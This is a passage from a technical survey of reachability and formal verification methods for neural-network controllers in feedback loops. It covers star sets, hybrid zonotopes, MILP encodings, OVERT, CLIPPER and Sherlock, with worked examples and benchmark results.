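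For the small loop, the relaxation introduces y₁ for the first neuron and y₂ for the second, and the next state is α + 0.5(y₂ − y₁). For a given α, this is largest when y₂ takes its largest permitted value, (1 − α)/2, and y₁ takes its smallest, the larger of α and 0. For α ≥ 0 the maximum is 0.25 + 0.25α, which reaches 0.5 at α = 1. Negative values of α give less. By symmetry the smallest next state is −0.5, so the relaxation also returns [−0.5, 0.5].

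This loop is a favorable case because the triangle has no slack at the two ends of the range, where the extreme next states happen to occur. If the input acted on the plant at full strength, x(k+1) = x(k) + u, every state would reach 0 in one step. But at α = 0 the triangle permits y₁ = 0 together with y₂ = 0.5, so the relaxation would add states up to 0.5 away from 0.

| Method | After one step of x + 0.5u | After one step of x + u |
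|---|---|---|
| True reachable set | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 only |
| Separate sets of states and inputs | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−2, 2] |
| Star set, exact | [−0.5, 0.5] | 0 only |
| Star set, triangle relaxation | [−0.5, 0.5] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

The 45 collision-avoidance networks, which were verified outside any control loop, show the same trade-off on a larger scale. For one of the properties, the exact star method took 1,371 seconds in total to prove the property for 42 networks and refute it for the other 3. The triangle relaxation took 52 seconds and proved it for 29 networks, while a zonotope method took 3 seconds and proved it for 2. The number of pieces in the exact method ranged from 88 to 70,631 across the networks, although the property was the same, so network size alone doesn't let an engineer predict how long an exact run will take.

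### Emergency braking and cruise control

In 2019, Tran, Cai and colleagues brought star sets to control loops in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, which presented an exact and an approximate algorithm for controllers trained by reinforcement learning. Besides checking a given initial set, they searched step by step for the critical starting condition that marks the limit of safe operation, which is often more useful to an engineer than a yes or no. The method verified controllers for emergency braking and adaptive cruise control, and the sizes of these controllers give the range of 50 to 200 neurons that Tran and Xiang report for star sets.

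The 2020 NNV paper by Tran and colleagues gives detailed results for cruise control. The requirement and the ReLU controller's size and control period are the same as in the first section, but the test is harder. The lead car brakes with a command of −5 instead of −2, and the initial gap is 59 to 62 instead of 79 to 100. The following car starts at a speed of 30 to 30.5.

Tran and colleagues ran the test with two plants. One is the nonlinear plant with drag, in continuous time. The other is linear because it omits the drag term, and it moves in discrete steps of 0.1 seconds. They divided the lead car's starting speed into six ranges, from 24–25 to 29–30 metres per second, and used the approximate star method throughout.

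With the linear plant, NNV verified the three ranges from 27 upwards in under 10 seconds each and falsified the three below 27 in 18 to 19 seconds each. With the nonlinear plant, it falsified all six ranges in 278 to 372 seconds each, taking 22.7 times as long on average.

When the approximate set overlaps the unsafe set, NNV simulates the system from 1,000 random starting states. It reports "unsafe" if any of these simulations violates the requirement and "unknown" otherwise. An "unsafe" result is therefore based on simulation and is not a proof.

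Tran and colleagues call the results for the nonlinear plant surprising. They attribute the results to training the controller on the linear model, and conclude that a small mismatch between model and reality can make a controller unsafe. That warning is sound in general, but drag alone seems too small to explain these results. At 30 metres per second, drag lowers a car's acceleration by about 0.045 metres per second squared, which changes its position by roughly half a metre over five seconds if the commands stay the same. Either the three safe ranges had very little margin, or the controller reacted strongly to small changes in its inputs, or the two models differed in some other way. One known difference is that a proof for the discrete plant covers only the 50 sampling instants, not the motion between them.

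The approximate method also gains much of its speed by enclosing all the stars in a box after each period, so that a single set enters the next. The shared coefficients still tie the input to the state within a period, but the box discards relations among the state variables from one period to the next, such as the fact that faster cars are also further along the road. This is the wrapping effect described in the first section. The exact method keeps these relations, but Tran and colleagues warn that its number of stars grows quickly over time.

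### Sigmoid, tanh and nonlinear plants

Outside the exact case listed in the coverage table, NNV over-approximates, and the losses have three different causes.

The first cause is a curved activation function. A star permits only linear inequalities on its coefficients, so it has to enclose a sigmoid or tanh curve between straight lines. Over the range [0, 1], for example, tanh lies above the straight line joining its two endpoints and below its tangents at 0 and 1. These three lines form a thin triangle around the curve, at most about 0.14 high. A wider input range gives a looser enclosure. Splitting the star makes the triangles thinner but, unlike with ReLU, never removes the error completely.

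Continuous time also introduces error, even for a linear plant. If the input stays constant between readings, the state at any moment is a linear function of the state and input at the last reading, so a tool could compute an exact star for that moment. But there are infinitely many such moments, so the tool has to enclose the whole motion between readings in a larger set.

A nonlinear plant's equations do not fit the star format. In TORA, the cart's acceleration contains the sine of the arm's angle. If the angle depends on a coefficient α, the next state contains the sine of that expression, which a star cannot include. For these plants NNV uses CORA, which encloses the plant's motion in zonotopes. NNV therefore converts sets back and forth between stars and zonotopes, and the plant's nonlinearity adds an error in every period. Tran and colleagues explain how shared coefficients preserve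 the relationship between state and input for linear plants, but they do not claim this for nonlinear ones.

### From NNV 1.0 to NNV3

The star set has remained the core of NNV through three versions, but recent development has gone mostly into networks outside control loops. According to *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), version 1.0 covered feedforward and convolutional networks as well as control loops. Version 2.0 added recurrent networks, networks defined by differential equations, and support for two standard formats, ONNX for networks and VNNLIB for requirements. For control loops, it added *hybrid automata*, plants that switch between several sets of equations.

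NNV3 extends the same definition of a star to video, graph-structured data and networks with uncertain weights. Support for uncertain weights could matter for a controller that runs on cheap hardware with rounded weights, but Tumlin and colleagues tested it on image classifiers. Their table of supported plants lists no additions for control loops since version 2.0.

Besides its sound methods, NNV3 has a new probabilistic mode for networks that are too large for exact analysis. This mode runs the network on sampled inputs and computes a set that contains the outputs with a stated probability. Because the guarantee is only statistical, a positive result from this mode does not count as "verified" in the sense used here, and engineers need to know which mode produced a result.

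The user chooses between exact and approximate stars. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) reports that, for isolated networks, the NNV team makes this choice for each benchmark according to the size of the network and of its input.

### Hybrid zonotopes and controllers with memory

Exact star methods store each piece as a separate set, whereas a *hybrid zonotope* stores all the pieces in one formula. Like an ordinary zonotope, it adds a weighted sum of vectors to a centre, but some of the coefficients can only be −1 or 1. The others range over [−1, 1], and linear equations connect the two kinds. Each choice of values for the two-valued coefficients gives at most one convex piece, so b of them can represent up to 2^b pieces.

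*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) uses this format for recurrent controllers. Each layer of a recurrent network reads the output of the layer before it and its own output from the previous step. A tool has to combine the sets of possible values for these two inputs without pairing values that come from different starting states. To do this, Zhang and Xu use the same coefficients and equations for both sets, which play the same role as the shared α in a star set.

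Each unstable ReLU adds one two-valued coefficient, four continuous ones and three equations. Storage therefore grows in proportion to the number of unstable neurons, whereas the number of separate stars could double with each one. Checking the result can still take exponential time, because testing whether a hybrid zonotope overlaps the unsafe set requires a mixed-integer linear program, and the solver may have to search many of the 2^b combinations of the b two-valued coefficients.

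Even an easy system can accumulate many of these coefficients. In the small loop, the whole reachable set straddles zero in every period, so both neurons are unstable each time. After 50 periods, the hybrid zonotope has 100 two-valued coefficients, while the exact star method still has two pieces.

To limit this growth, Zhang and Xu let the user cap the number of two-valued coefficients. They rank the unstable neurons across all layers and time steps by the area of their triangles, which is −lh/2. They treat the neurons with the largest triangles exactly until they reach the cap, and use the triangle relaxation for the rest. Raising the cap never makes the computed set larger, and a cap that covers every unstable neuron makes the set exact.

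The calculation produces a set of pairs, each made up of a starting state and the state it leads to after t steps. Restricting the starting states to the initial set gives the ordinary reachable set. Restricting the later states to the unsafe set gives the *backward reachable set*, which contains every starting state that leads to a violation at step t. Zhang and Xu recommend the forward calculation for proving safety, because the backward calculation has to begin with the whole range of possible states, which usually makes more neurons unstable. The backward set is useful after a proof fails, since it shows which starting states caused the failure.

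Zhang and Xu's main example has two carts connected by springs and dampers, with four state variables and a control period of 0.1 seconds. They trained a recurrent network with eight units to imitate an optimisation-based controller. The number of unstable neurons rises from three at step 2 to nine at step 5, so a budget of nine gives exact sets for the whole test. With a budget of two, the computed sets contain the exact ones but are larger. Zhang and Xu give no run times, and five steps is a short horizon compared with the car's 50.

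"Exact" also has a narrower meaning here than for star sets with a known linear plant. Zhang and Xu replaced the carts' equations with a second recurrent network of four units, trained on simulated data. The computed sets are exact for the loop formed by the two networks. A proof about the carts themselves would also need a bound on the difference between the trained plant network and the real equations, which the paper does not provide.

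## Finite-state models and solver encodings in discrete time

Star sets and hybrid zonotopes describe the states a system can be in after each step. In discrete time, a tool can also use a general-purpose solver for most of the computation. A *finite-state model* divides the state space into regions and records which region can lead to which, so safety can be proved by searching a graph. A *solver encoding* expresses the plant, the controller and the requirement as a single optimisation problem covering one or more control periods.

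### A robot that steers by LiDAR

In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) built a finite-state model for a robot that moves among obstacles in a flat workspace. A LiDAR scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along N laser beams, and a ReLU network turns these readings into the control input. The plant is linear, x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t), the obstacles are polygons, and the scanner keeps a fixed heading, as on a quadrotor that never turns about its vertical axis. The robot must never hit an obstacle or the edge of the workspace. The method computes a set of starting states from which the robot is safe, instead of checking a given initial set.

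The ReLU network is piecewise linear, but the scanner's readings can jump as the robot moves, because a beam can slip past the corner of one obstacle and land on another. Sun and colleagues therefore divide the workspace into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge. To find the borders of these regions, they draw a line from every corner in the direction opposite to each beam, until it meets an obstacle. These lines mark the positions where a beam passes from one edge to the next.

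Inside a region, the reading is an affine function of the robot's position. For example, if a beam points right and hits the vertical wall x = 10, a robot at (p, q) receives the reading (10 − p, 0). The formula for a slanted edge is different but also affine, because the beam's direction is fixed and the edge is straight.

| Corners | Beams | Regions | Time to partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 111 | 0.02 s |
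| 8 | 118 | 17,237 | 5.5 s |
| 12 | 120 | 23,347 | 8.1 s |
| 12 | 298 | 142,487 | 87 s |

Real scanners provide about 270 angles, according to Sun and colleagues, so the partition itself is affordable at a realistic size.

### Searching the graph for safe starting states

The robot's state also includes quantities such as velocity, which the method divides into intervals of width ε. Each combination of a workspace region and a set of intervals becomes a node of the graph. An edge from node s to node s′ means that at least one state in s moves into s′ in one step. The algorithm starts with every possible edge and deletes those that it can prove impossible. To save tests, it first checks whether the robot can move from s into a large region made of many small ones. If the robot cannot, it deletes the edges from s to all the small ones at once.

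The search then runs backwards. It marks every node that touches an obstacle as unsafe, then every node with an edge to an unsafe node, and repeats this until it finds no new ones. It must stop because the graph is finite. A robot that starts in an unmarked node never hits an obstacle, however long it runs. The other methods in the coverage table prove properties only over a finite horizon.

The method does not contradict the undecidability result, because it can mark safe states as unsafe. Suppose states in region a lead only to the left half of region b, and only the right half of b leads to an obstacle. No trajectory goes from a through b to the obstacle, but the graph contains that path, so the search marks a as unsafe. Tran and Xiang's survey lists the method as exact, but only the test for each edge is exact, not the final set of safe states. A smaller ε can remove some false paths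 but requires more nodes.

As in any discrete-time proof, a robot that jumps over a thin obstacle between two steps counts as safe.

### Satisfiability modulo convex programming

To test an edge, the algorithm must find out whether any state x in s has its next state in s′. The regions, the plant, the scanner formula and the network's weights all give linear constraints, and only the ReLUs do not. Each neuron, with input z and output y, therefore receives a true-or-false variable b:

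- if b is true, then y = z and z ≥ 0;
- if b is false, then y = 0 and z < 0.

*Satisfiability modulo convex programming* divides the problem between two solvers. A Boolean solver proposes an on/off pattern for the neurons without using the weights or the plant. A convex solver then checks whether the linear constraints for that pattern can all be satisfied at once. If they can, the edge stays. Otherwise, the convex solver returns a minimal set of conflicting constraints, and the Boolean solver excludes every pattern that contains the same conflict. For instance, a rule that two particular neurons cannot both be on removes a quarter of all patterns.

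As an example of the procedure, a tool might have to decide whether the loop x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u, with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), moves any state in [0.5, 1] into [0.6, 1].

1. The Boolean solver proposes that both neurons are on. The second neuron's input is −x, which cannot be positive or zero when x is at least 0.5. The solver learns that the second neuron must be off.
2. It proposes that both neurons are off. The first neuron's input is x, which cannot be negative here, so the solver learns that the first neuron must be on.
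3. Only one pattern is left, with the first neuron on and the second off. Then u = −x and the next state is 0.5x, which is at most 0.5 and cannot lie in [0.6, 1].

No pattern remains, so the algorithm deletes the edge.

The first two conflicts depend only on the starting region. Sun and colleagues find all such conflicts once per region and reuse them for every edge that leaves that region. In one region, this preprocessing took 2.8 seconds and cut the possible patterns of a 32-neuron network from 4.3 billion to 11.

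The preprocessing takes much longer for deeper networks. It found 68 possible patterns in 43 seconds for a network with 102 neurons in a single hidden layer. With the same number of neurons in two hidden layers, it found 58 patterns in 293 seconds. A network with three hidden layers and only 62 neurons took three and a half hours. Sun and colleagues explain that conflicts among early neurons exclude more patterns, so a deeper network needs more conflicts.

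Testing an edge is fast once preprocessing has found the conflicts. For a network of 32 neurons in three layers, the test took 0.4 seconds with preprocessing and 389 seconds without it. Most of the larger networks exceeded the one-hour limit without preprocessing, but none took more than 194 seconds with it. These times exclude the preprocessing itself, which saves time overall only because many edges share it.

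Sun and colleagues timed each stage separately and did not report a complete run. A rough estimate suggests that a complete run would take too long when there are many regions. They report half a second for a network with 82 neurons in one layer. If a single edge takes that long, 111 regions, with about 12,000 ordered pairs, would need 1.7 hours, and 17,237 regions, with 297 million pairs, would need nearly five years. Testing large regions first avoids many of these pairs, but dividing the velocities into intervals adds many more.

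### The big-M encoding of a ReLU

A mixed-integer linear program, or MILP, is a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must be integers. It can express the choice between "on" and "off" without a separate Boolean solver. Let z be a neuron's input, with known bounds l < 0 < h, let y be its output, and let b be a binary variable that is 0 or 1. The following constraints describe y = max(0, z) exactly:

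y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y ≤ h·b,  y ≤ z − l(1 − b).

For b = 1, the second and fourth constraints force y = z, and the first then requires z ≥ 0. For b = 0, the first and third force y = 0, and the second requires z ≤ 0. In either case, l and h are large enough that the remaining constraint has no effect. Engineers call this a *big-M encoding*, after the letter often used for such a large constant.

If b may take any value between 0 and 1, eliminating it from the constraints gives exactly the triangle relaxation from the previous section. A MILP solver usually starts with this relaxation, then fixes binary variables one by one and discards any branch whose bound is enough to decide it. The approximate star method uses only this relaxation, whereas a MILP solver continues until it has an exact answer or runs out of time.

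Tight bounds l and h make the triangle smaller and reduce branching. Loose bounds also cause numerical problems, which is one reason Sun and colleagues preferred their own method. For example, if h is a million and the solver accepts 0.000001 as zero, a neuron that is off could output 1.

### Unrolling the loop over k steps

To cover several control periods, the tool copies the constraints for each period and links the copies through the plant's equations. For a linear plant, the program contains the states x(0) to x(k), the inputs u(0) to u(k−1), one copy of the network per period, and the constraints x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Bu(t). To check for a violation at step k, the tool adds the constraint that x(k) lies in the unsafe set. If the solver proves that the constraints have no solution, the system is safe at that step. If it finds a solution, the values of x(0) to x(k) form a violating trajectory,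 up to rounding.

The car's controller has 100 neurons. Without the drag term, and with 0.1-second time steps, the program therefore has at most 100 binary variables for one period, 1,000 for ten and 5,000 for all 50. It often needs far fewer, because only unstable neurons require a binary variable.

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) counts the unstable neurons in a TORA controller with 300 neurons. CROWN, which bounds the neurons' inputs by carrying linear bounds through the network, left 53 unstable, compared with 126 for a simpler method.

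An engineer can also choose how many periods each program covers. The option that takes the least computation is to solve one period at a time, finding the smallest and largest value of each state variable and passing the resulting box to the next period. Each program is small, and it still links every input to the state that produced it. But passing on only a box brings back the wrapping effect. A program that spans k periods needs no box until step k, but it has k times as many binary variables. For Unicycle, a car model with a 50-step horizon, Akinwande and colleagues compromise by solving five blocks of ten steps.

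### Nonlinear plants as piecewise-linear bounds

A MILP cannot contain a sine or a product of two state variables. *OVERT* (Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues, 2021) therefore encloses nonlinear functions between piecewise-linear bounds that are as tight as possible. The bounds are designed to fit into verification tools for ReLU networks. This works because a line that changes slope from s₁ to s₂ at the point c equals a straight line of slope s₁ plus (s₂ − s₁)·ReLU(x − c), so the solver can handle the plant as a few more neurons.

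OVERT bounds a convex function of one variable from above with line segments between points on the curve, and from below with tangents. It places the points to minimize the area between the bounds and the curve. For a concave function, the tangents are above and the segments below. If a function is convex in some places and concave in others, OVERT first splits it at the points where its curvature changes sign.

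In TORA, the arm's angle starts between −0.4 and −0.3, where the sine curves upward. A straight line between the endpoints lies at most 0.0004 above it. The equation multiplies the sine by 0.1, so the error in the cart's acceleration is about 0.00004. Halving the interval would divide the error by four.

With these bounds, an MILP solution may describe a trajectory that satisfies the enclosure but not the real equations, so the tool has to check it against those equations before it can report a violation.

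Functions of several variables need another step. For example, Unicycle's position changes at the rates v·cos(θ) and v·sin(θ), where v is the speed and θ the heading. OVERTVerify, the verifier built on OVERT, bounds the cosine and adds the multiplication to the program as further constraints. OvertPoly, by Akinwande and colleagues, instead computes a lower and an upper value for the whole product at each point of a grid over v and θ. It then divides the grid into triangles and interpolates these values between the corners of each triangle. The result is a *polyhedral enclosure*, a region with flat faces that contains the function's graph.

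To add two functions, OvertPoly adds their bounds at every grid point. For a product, it applies interval arithmetic within each grid cell, then keeps the weakest bound from the cells that meet at each point. This is fast but gives loose bounds, so the tool can instead use a McCormick envelope, a standard set of linear inequalities for products. On five steps of Unicycle, the envelope made the computed set 56 percent smaller and raised the run time from 20 to 24 seconds.

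The enclosure needs binary variables too, because the solver has to select the triangle that contains the current state. A grid of four by four cells has 32 triangles. With one binary variable per triangle, Unicycle's two products need 640 binary variables over ten steps, on top of up to 5,000 for its controller's 500 neurons. Numbering the triangles in binary code reduces the 640 to 100. On the actual benchmark, this encoding shortened the run on 30 steps of Unicycle only from 1,949 to 1,634 seconds. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that the number of binary variables is not the main cause of long run times.

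Leaving out equations that a given state variable does not depend on saved more time. In the car benchmark, each of the six state variables depends on only two or three others, and leaving out the unneeded equations cut the run time from 186 to 12 seconds.

| Benchmark | OVERTVerify | OvertPoly | Extra volume of OvertPoly's final set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum, 20 steps | 0.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.5% |
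| Car with drag, 50 steps | 111 s | 12 s | 1.5% |
| TORA, 20 steps | 984 s | 562 s | 3.5% |
| Unicycle, 50 steps | 16,348 s | 3,941 s | 59% |

OvertPoly is faster on the three harder problems and loses little precision on two of them, but the loss can become severe in higher dimensions. On an aircraft model with six state variables, OVERTVerify took more than three hours when the program spanned three steps. OvertPoly took less than three hours with 20 steps, but by then its sets were several orders of magnitude larger.

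These problems also differ somewhat from the competition's. The TORA in this test runs for 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, so the proof covers two seconds instead of the 20 in the benchmark description.

Both tools require a ReLU controller because a MILP must become linear once its integers are fixed. One binary variable per neuron encodes ReLU exactly, but sigmoid and tanh have no exact piecewise-linear form. A developer could enclose each curve in piecewise-linear bounds, as OVERT does for the plant's sine, but every neuron would then add an error and might need several binary variables. The errors and variables would add up far more in a network with hundreds of neurons than in a plant with one or two nonlinear terms.

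### Forward and backward at once: FABRIC

Errors accumulate with every step, so a shorter analysis is usually tighter. FABRIC shortens the analysis by working forwards from the initial set and backwards from the goal or the unsafe set. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues outlined the idea in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (January 2026) and developed it further in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026).

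In the small loop, suppose every trajectory from [−1, 1] must be in [−0.1, 0.1] after four steps. The state halves at each step, so two steps forward give [−0.25, 0.25] and two steps back from the goal give [−0.4, 0.4]. The first interval lies inside the second, which proves the requirement without computing more than two steps in either direction.

With disturbances, whether a state is "two steps back" from a target can depend on the disturbance. For example, a gust of wind might push the system into the target from a state that would miss it in calm air. To prove that the system reaches a goal, the tool needs the states that *must* reach it under every disturbance, but to prove that the system avoids an unsafe set, it needs the states that *may* reach that set under at least one. The January paper uses the "must" definition for both purposes, which would miss states that only some disturbances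 drive into the unsafe set. FABRIC defines the two backward sets separately.

The requirement also determines the direction in which the tool may err. For an unsafe set, the backward set may be too large. The tool uses the same MILP as before, but restricts the next state to the unsafe set and looks for the smallest and largest values of the current one. For a goal, the backward set must not be too large, since every state in it has to succeed. The tool starts from a box that is too large and looks for a smaller box inside it whose computed image stays within the goal. Akinwande and colleagues describe three ways to find one:

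- shrink the box around its centre until the check succeeds;
- simulate many sample points, draw a box around those that succeed, and check it;
- solve a small MILP for the largest box that contains none of the failed samples, and check that.

Backward steps add their own errors. They also share the drawback that Zhang and Xu noted, because they start from a wide range of possible states. FABRIC therefore restricts the analysis to a bounded operating region and lets the user choose how to divide the steps between forward and backward. Akinwande and colleagues report that combining the two improves on existing reachability analysis, but the method still assumes a ReLU controller.

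### CLIPPER: branching over the plant and the network

MILP solvers spend most of their time bounding relaxed problems and splitting them when the bounds are too loose. The fastest verifiers for isolated networks do the same but compute the bounds by linear bound propagation, which runs on graphics processors and handles many subproblems in parallel. CLIPPER, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) presented in *Closing the Loop* in September, applies this approach to the whole control loop. It keeps OvertPoly's enclosures of the plant but drops the MILP.

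Linear bound propagation needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound for each nonlinear function over a box, but a polyhedral enclosure has many facets. CLIPPER therefore places one plane below the enclosure and one above it. The lower plane can have any slope, and CLIPPER raises it until it touches the lowest grid point relative to that slope. The bound holds for every slope, so CLIPPER can improve the slopes with gradient steps.

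The function x² on [−1, 1] shows how this step loosens the bounds and how splitting the interval tightens them again. On a grid at −1, 0 and 1, two tangents give lower values of 0.75, −0.25 and 0.75, and the upper values are 1, 0 and 1. With horizontal lines, the bounds are −0.25 and 1, a gap of 1.25. If the tool splits the interval at 0, it can use the bounds x − 0.25 and x on the right half, and the gap shrinks to 0.25. The left half is symmetric.

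CLIPPER unrolls the control loop over the horizon and then repeats the following steps:

1. Choose a subproblem and compute linear bounds for it.
2. If the bounds prove the requirement, discard the subproblem.
3. If the tool finds a counterexample, return it and stop.
4. Otherwise, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

The proof is complete when no subproblem remains. A split can divide the range of a neuron's input, for example at zero for a ReLU. It can also divide the range of a state variable at any time step, which tightens every enclosure that depends on that variable. CLIPPER chooses the split that it estimates will affect the final bound most.

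CLIPPER does not require a piecewise-linear activation function, because sigmoid and tanh also have linear bounds over an interval. The main restriction of the MILP tools, OVERTVerify and OvertPoly, is that they require ReLU. They support four of the twelve competition problems in the test, and the ReLU requirement rules out seven of the other eight. Akinwande and colleagues report that CLIPPER accepts all twelve and is between 3.5 and 1,000 times as fast on the four that the MILP tools support.

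They also tested two of CLIPPER's design choices separately. The first test compared CLIPPER's method of bounding a whole product, such as v·cos(θ), between planes with the usual approach of bounding the cosine first and then the multiplication. Without any splitting, the usual approach produced sets 3.3 times smaller after 15 steps of Unicycle, but took 88 seconds, compared with 12 for CLIPPER's method. CLIPPER's relaxation is therefore looser, and the tool depends on splitting to recover the precision.

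The second test compared splitting at any time step with splitting only the initial set, using 96 pieces in each case. Splitting at any step gave final sets 1.4 times smaller on Unicycle and 1.7 times smaller on the aircraft model. It also took 25 and 15 percent longer, respectively, and the simpler strategy could have processed more pieces in that time. The test therefore shows an advantage for the same number of pieces, but not necessarily for the same running time. Neither test measures how much the neuron splits contribute.

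CLIPPER still returns each reachable set as an upright box, so it suffers from the wrapping effect when the set rotates. Akinwande and colleagues think this is probably why CORA, which uses more flexible sets, is faster on the Unicycle benchmark (13 seconds against CLIPPER's 79). The OvertPoly paper had reported that CORA crashed on Unicycle. Since CORA completed it here, the crash was probably due more to the set-up of the earlier test than to a limit of CORA's method.

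## ReLU controllers on nonlinear continuous plants: Sherlock

OVERTVerify and the other MILP tools model the plant in discrete time. Sherlock also uses a MILP solver for its ReLU controller, but it uses Flow* for the plant, a tool that handles nonlinear differential equations in continuous time. Flow* computes with Taylor models, so Sherlock has to convert the controller into a Taylor model too.

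### Taylor models and Flow*

A *Taylor model* of a function f over a box D is a polynomial p together with an interval I such that f(x) lies in p(x) + I for every x in D. The polynomial describes how f depends on x, and the interval covers the remaining error. Wang and colleagues point out that p can be any polynomial approximation, not just a Taylor expansion. To add two Taylor models, a tool adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. To multiply them, it multiplies the polynomials and moves any terms above a chosen degree into the interval.

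The equation x′ = −x² shows how a Taylor model follows a plant through time. Let the starting state x₀ be anywhere in [0, 1], and take a time step of 0.1. The solution has to satisfy

x(t) = x₀ − ∫₀ᵗ x(s)² ds.

The tool finds an enclosure in three steps:

1. It puts the crude guess x(s) = x₀ into the right-hand side, which gives x₀ − x₀²t. This becomes the polynomial.
2. It guesses an error interval, say [−0.013, 0.013].
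3. It puts the polynomial plus the whole interval into the right-hand side. For every t up to 0.1, the result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.0126, so it lies inside the guess.

A fixed-point theorem then guarantees that the true solution also lies inside. If the third step fails, the tool can retry with a wider interval or a shorter time step.

At t = 0.1 the state is x₀ − 0.1x₀², to within 0.013. Over all starting states this gives [−0.013, 0.913], while the true set is [0, 0.909]. Interval arithmetic uses only the fact that x² lies between 0 and 1, and gives [−0.1, 1].

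Flow* starts the next time step from this Taylor model and repeats the calculation. This produces a chain of enclosures, called *flowpipes*, that each cover every moment of their time step. The polynomials remain functions of x₀, so the tool can still relate a late state to its initial state. A higher degree makes the intervals smaller but adds terms to the calculation. In the example, adding the term x₀³t² would cut the error to about a tenth.

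The intervals are still subject to the wrapping effect. Flow* has an option, *symbolic remainders*, that delays boxing them for a limited number of steps, and Sherlock's developers used it in all their closed-loop tests.

### Finding the largest output of a ReLU network

Sherlock began as a tool for analyzing neural networks on their own. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses it to find the smallest and largest output of a ReLU network over a polyhedron of inputs, to within a tolerance δ. A single MILP with the big-M encoding could solve this problem directly, but often slowly. Sherlock instead alternates between a fast local search and an easier MILP.

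The local search starts at some input and computes the network's gradient there. The network is linear in the region around that input where the same neurons stay on, so a single linear program finds the best point in the region. The search continues from that point until it can no longer improve the result.

The local search may have stopped at a peak that is not the highest. Sherlock therefore uses the MILP solver to check whether any input gives an output at least δ above the best value so far. If the solver finds one, the local search resumes from that input. If the solver proves that none exists, the best value plus δ is an upper bound on the output.

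Suppose Sherlock is maximizing y = ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x) over [−1, 1], with δ = 0.001. A local search that starts at x = −0.3 moves left and stops at the local maximum x = −1, where y = 0.5. The MILP solver looks for an output of at least 0.501 and returns, for example, x = 0.7. The local search then climbs to x = 1, where y = 1. The solver finds no input with an output of 1.001 or more, so Sherlock returns 1.001 as the upper bound. The procedure always ends because every round raises the value by at least δ and the output is bounded on a bounded input set.

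How much the local search helps depends on the network. Dutta, Kushner and colleagues compared Sherlock with a single MILP on one processor core. For a network with 3,057 neurons in 19 layers, Sherlock took 1 hour 7 minutes and the single MILP took 15 hours. For a network with 1,000 neurons in one layer, the single MILP was faster, taking 36 seconds to Sherlock's 80.

The run time also depends on how many weights are nonzero. In the 2017 tests on random networks with ten inputs and five layers of 50 neurons, Sherlock finished 99 out of 100 within 20 minutes when only 5 percent of the weights were nonzero. It finished 8 when 20 percent were nonzero, and none when half were.

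### Why the output range is not enough

The 2017 paper also bounded the output of a 500-neuron controller for a plant with three state variables, x′ = z³ − y, y′ = z and z′ = u. When all three state variables are between −0.5 and 0.5, the control input u lies between about −2.69 and 3.00. These bounds are tight but of little use for analyzing the closed loop. A later benchmark with the same plant has a control period of 0.5 seconds, in which such inputs could change z by anything from −1.3 to 1.5, widening the range of possible z-values from 1 to almost 4.

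Dutta and colleagues tried this combination of Flow* and output ranges in their 2019 paper on closed loops. On TORA, with an initial set only 0.01 wide in each direction, the error after two control periods was too large to continue. The main cause is dependency loss, although they attribute the error to the wrapping effect.

Another option would be to run Flow* separately on each linear patch of the ReLU controller. The tool would then have to handle many patches and cut its flowpipes along the patch borders, and this cutting makes the flowpipes less precise.

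### A polynomial in place of the controller

The 2019 method replaces the network by a polynomial that is valid only on the current set of states. In every control period it goes through four steps:

1. Take the Taylor model X of the states at the moment when the controller reads them.
2. Find a polynomial q and an error interval J such that the network's output lies in q(x) + J for every state x in X.
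3. Compute the control input as q(X) + J, using Taylor model arithmetic.
4. Let Flow* follow the plant for one period under this input.

The third step preserves the input's dependence on the state, except for J, which is independent of the state. X is already a polynomial in the starting state, so q(X) is a polynomial in the same variables. These variables play the same role as the shared coefficients α of a star set. When the plant's equations combine state and input, terms in these variables can cancel.

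Sherlock finds q by evaluating the network at sample points in the set and fitting a polynomial by least squares. The fit penalises large coefficients because they would make the error hard to bound. It starts with a linear polynomial and adds quadratic terms only to correct what the linear part misses.

For a fit that one can do by hand, take the plant x′ = u with a control period of 0.5 seconds and the controller u = −ReLU(x), and let x start anywhere in [−1, 1]. The input is constant during the period, so the next state is x + 0.5u. The least-squares line for ReLU(x) on this interval is 0.5x + 0.25. ReLU is 0.25 below the line at x = 0 and 0.25 above it at both ends, and the difference is never larger than that. The control input is therefore −0.5x − 0.25, give or take 0.25, and the next state is

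x + 0.5(−0.5x − 0.25 ± 0.25) = 0.75x − 0.125 ± 0.125.

| What the tool knows about u | Next state |
|---|---|
| The exact formula, −ReLU(x) | [−1, 0.5] |
| The output range, [−1, 0] | [−1.5, 1] |
| The line, with error ±0.25 | [−1, 0.75] |
| A quadratic, with error between −0.04 and 0.094 | [−1.05, 0.52] |

The line allows inputs up to 0.5, but only where x is negative, so it still gives a smaller set of next states than the output range does. The quadratic in the last row is −(0.094 + 0.5x + 0.469x²).

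Fitting the whole network at once can also give a smaller error. In the small loop from the first section, the controller −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) equals −x, so fitting a line to its output gives −x with no error. A tool that fitted a line to each of the two neurons and added the results would also get −x, but with an error of ±0.5.

### Bounding the error of the fit

The error interval must cover the difference between the network F and the polynomial q over the whole set, not just at the sample points. Finding the largest difference directly would mean optimising a nonlinear function with many binary variables. Dutta and colleagues report that solvers could not do this even for tiny networks.

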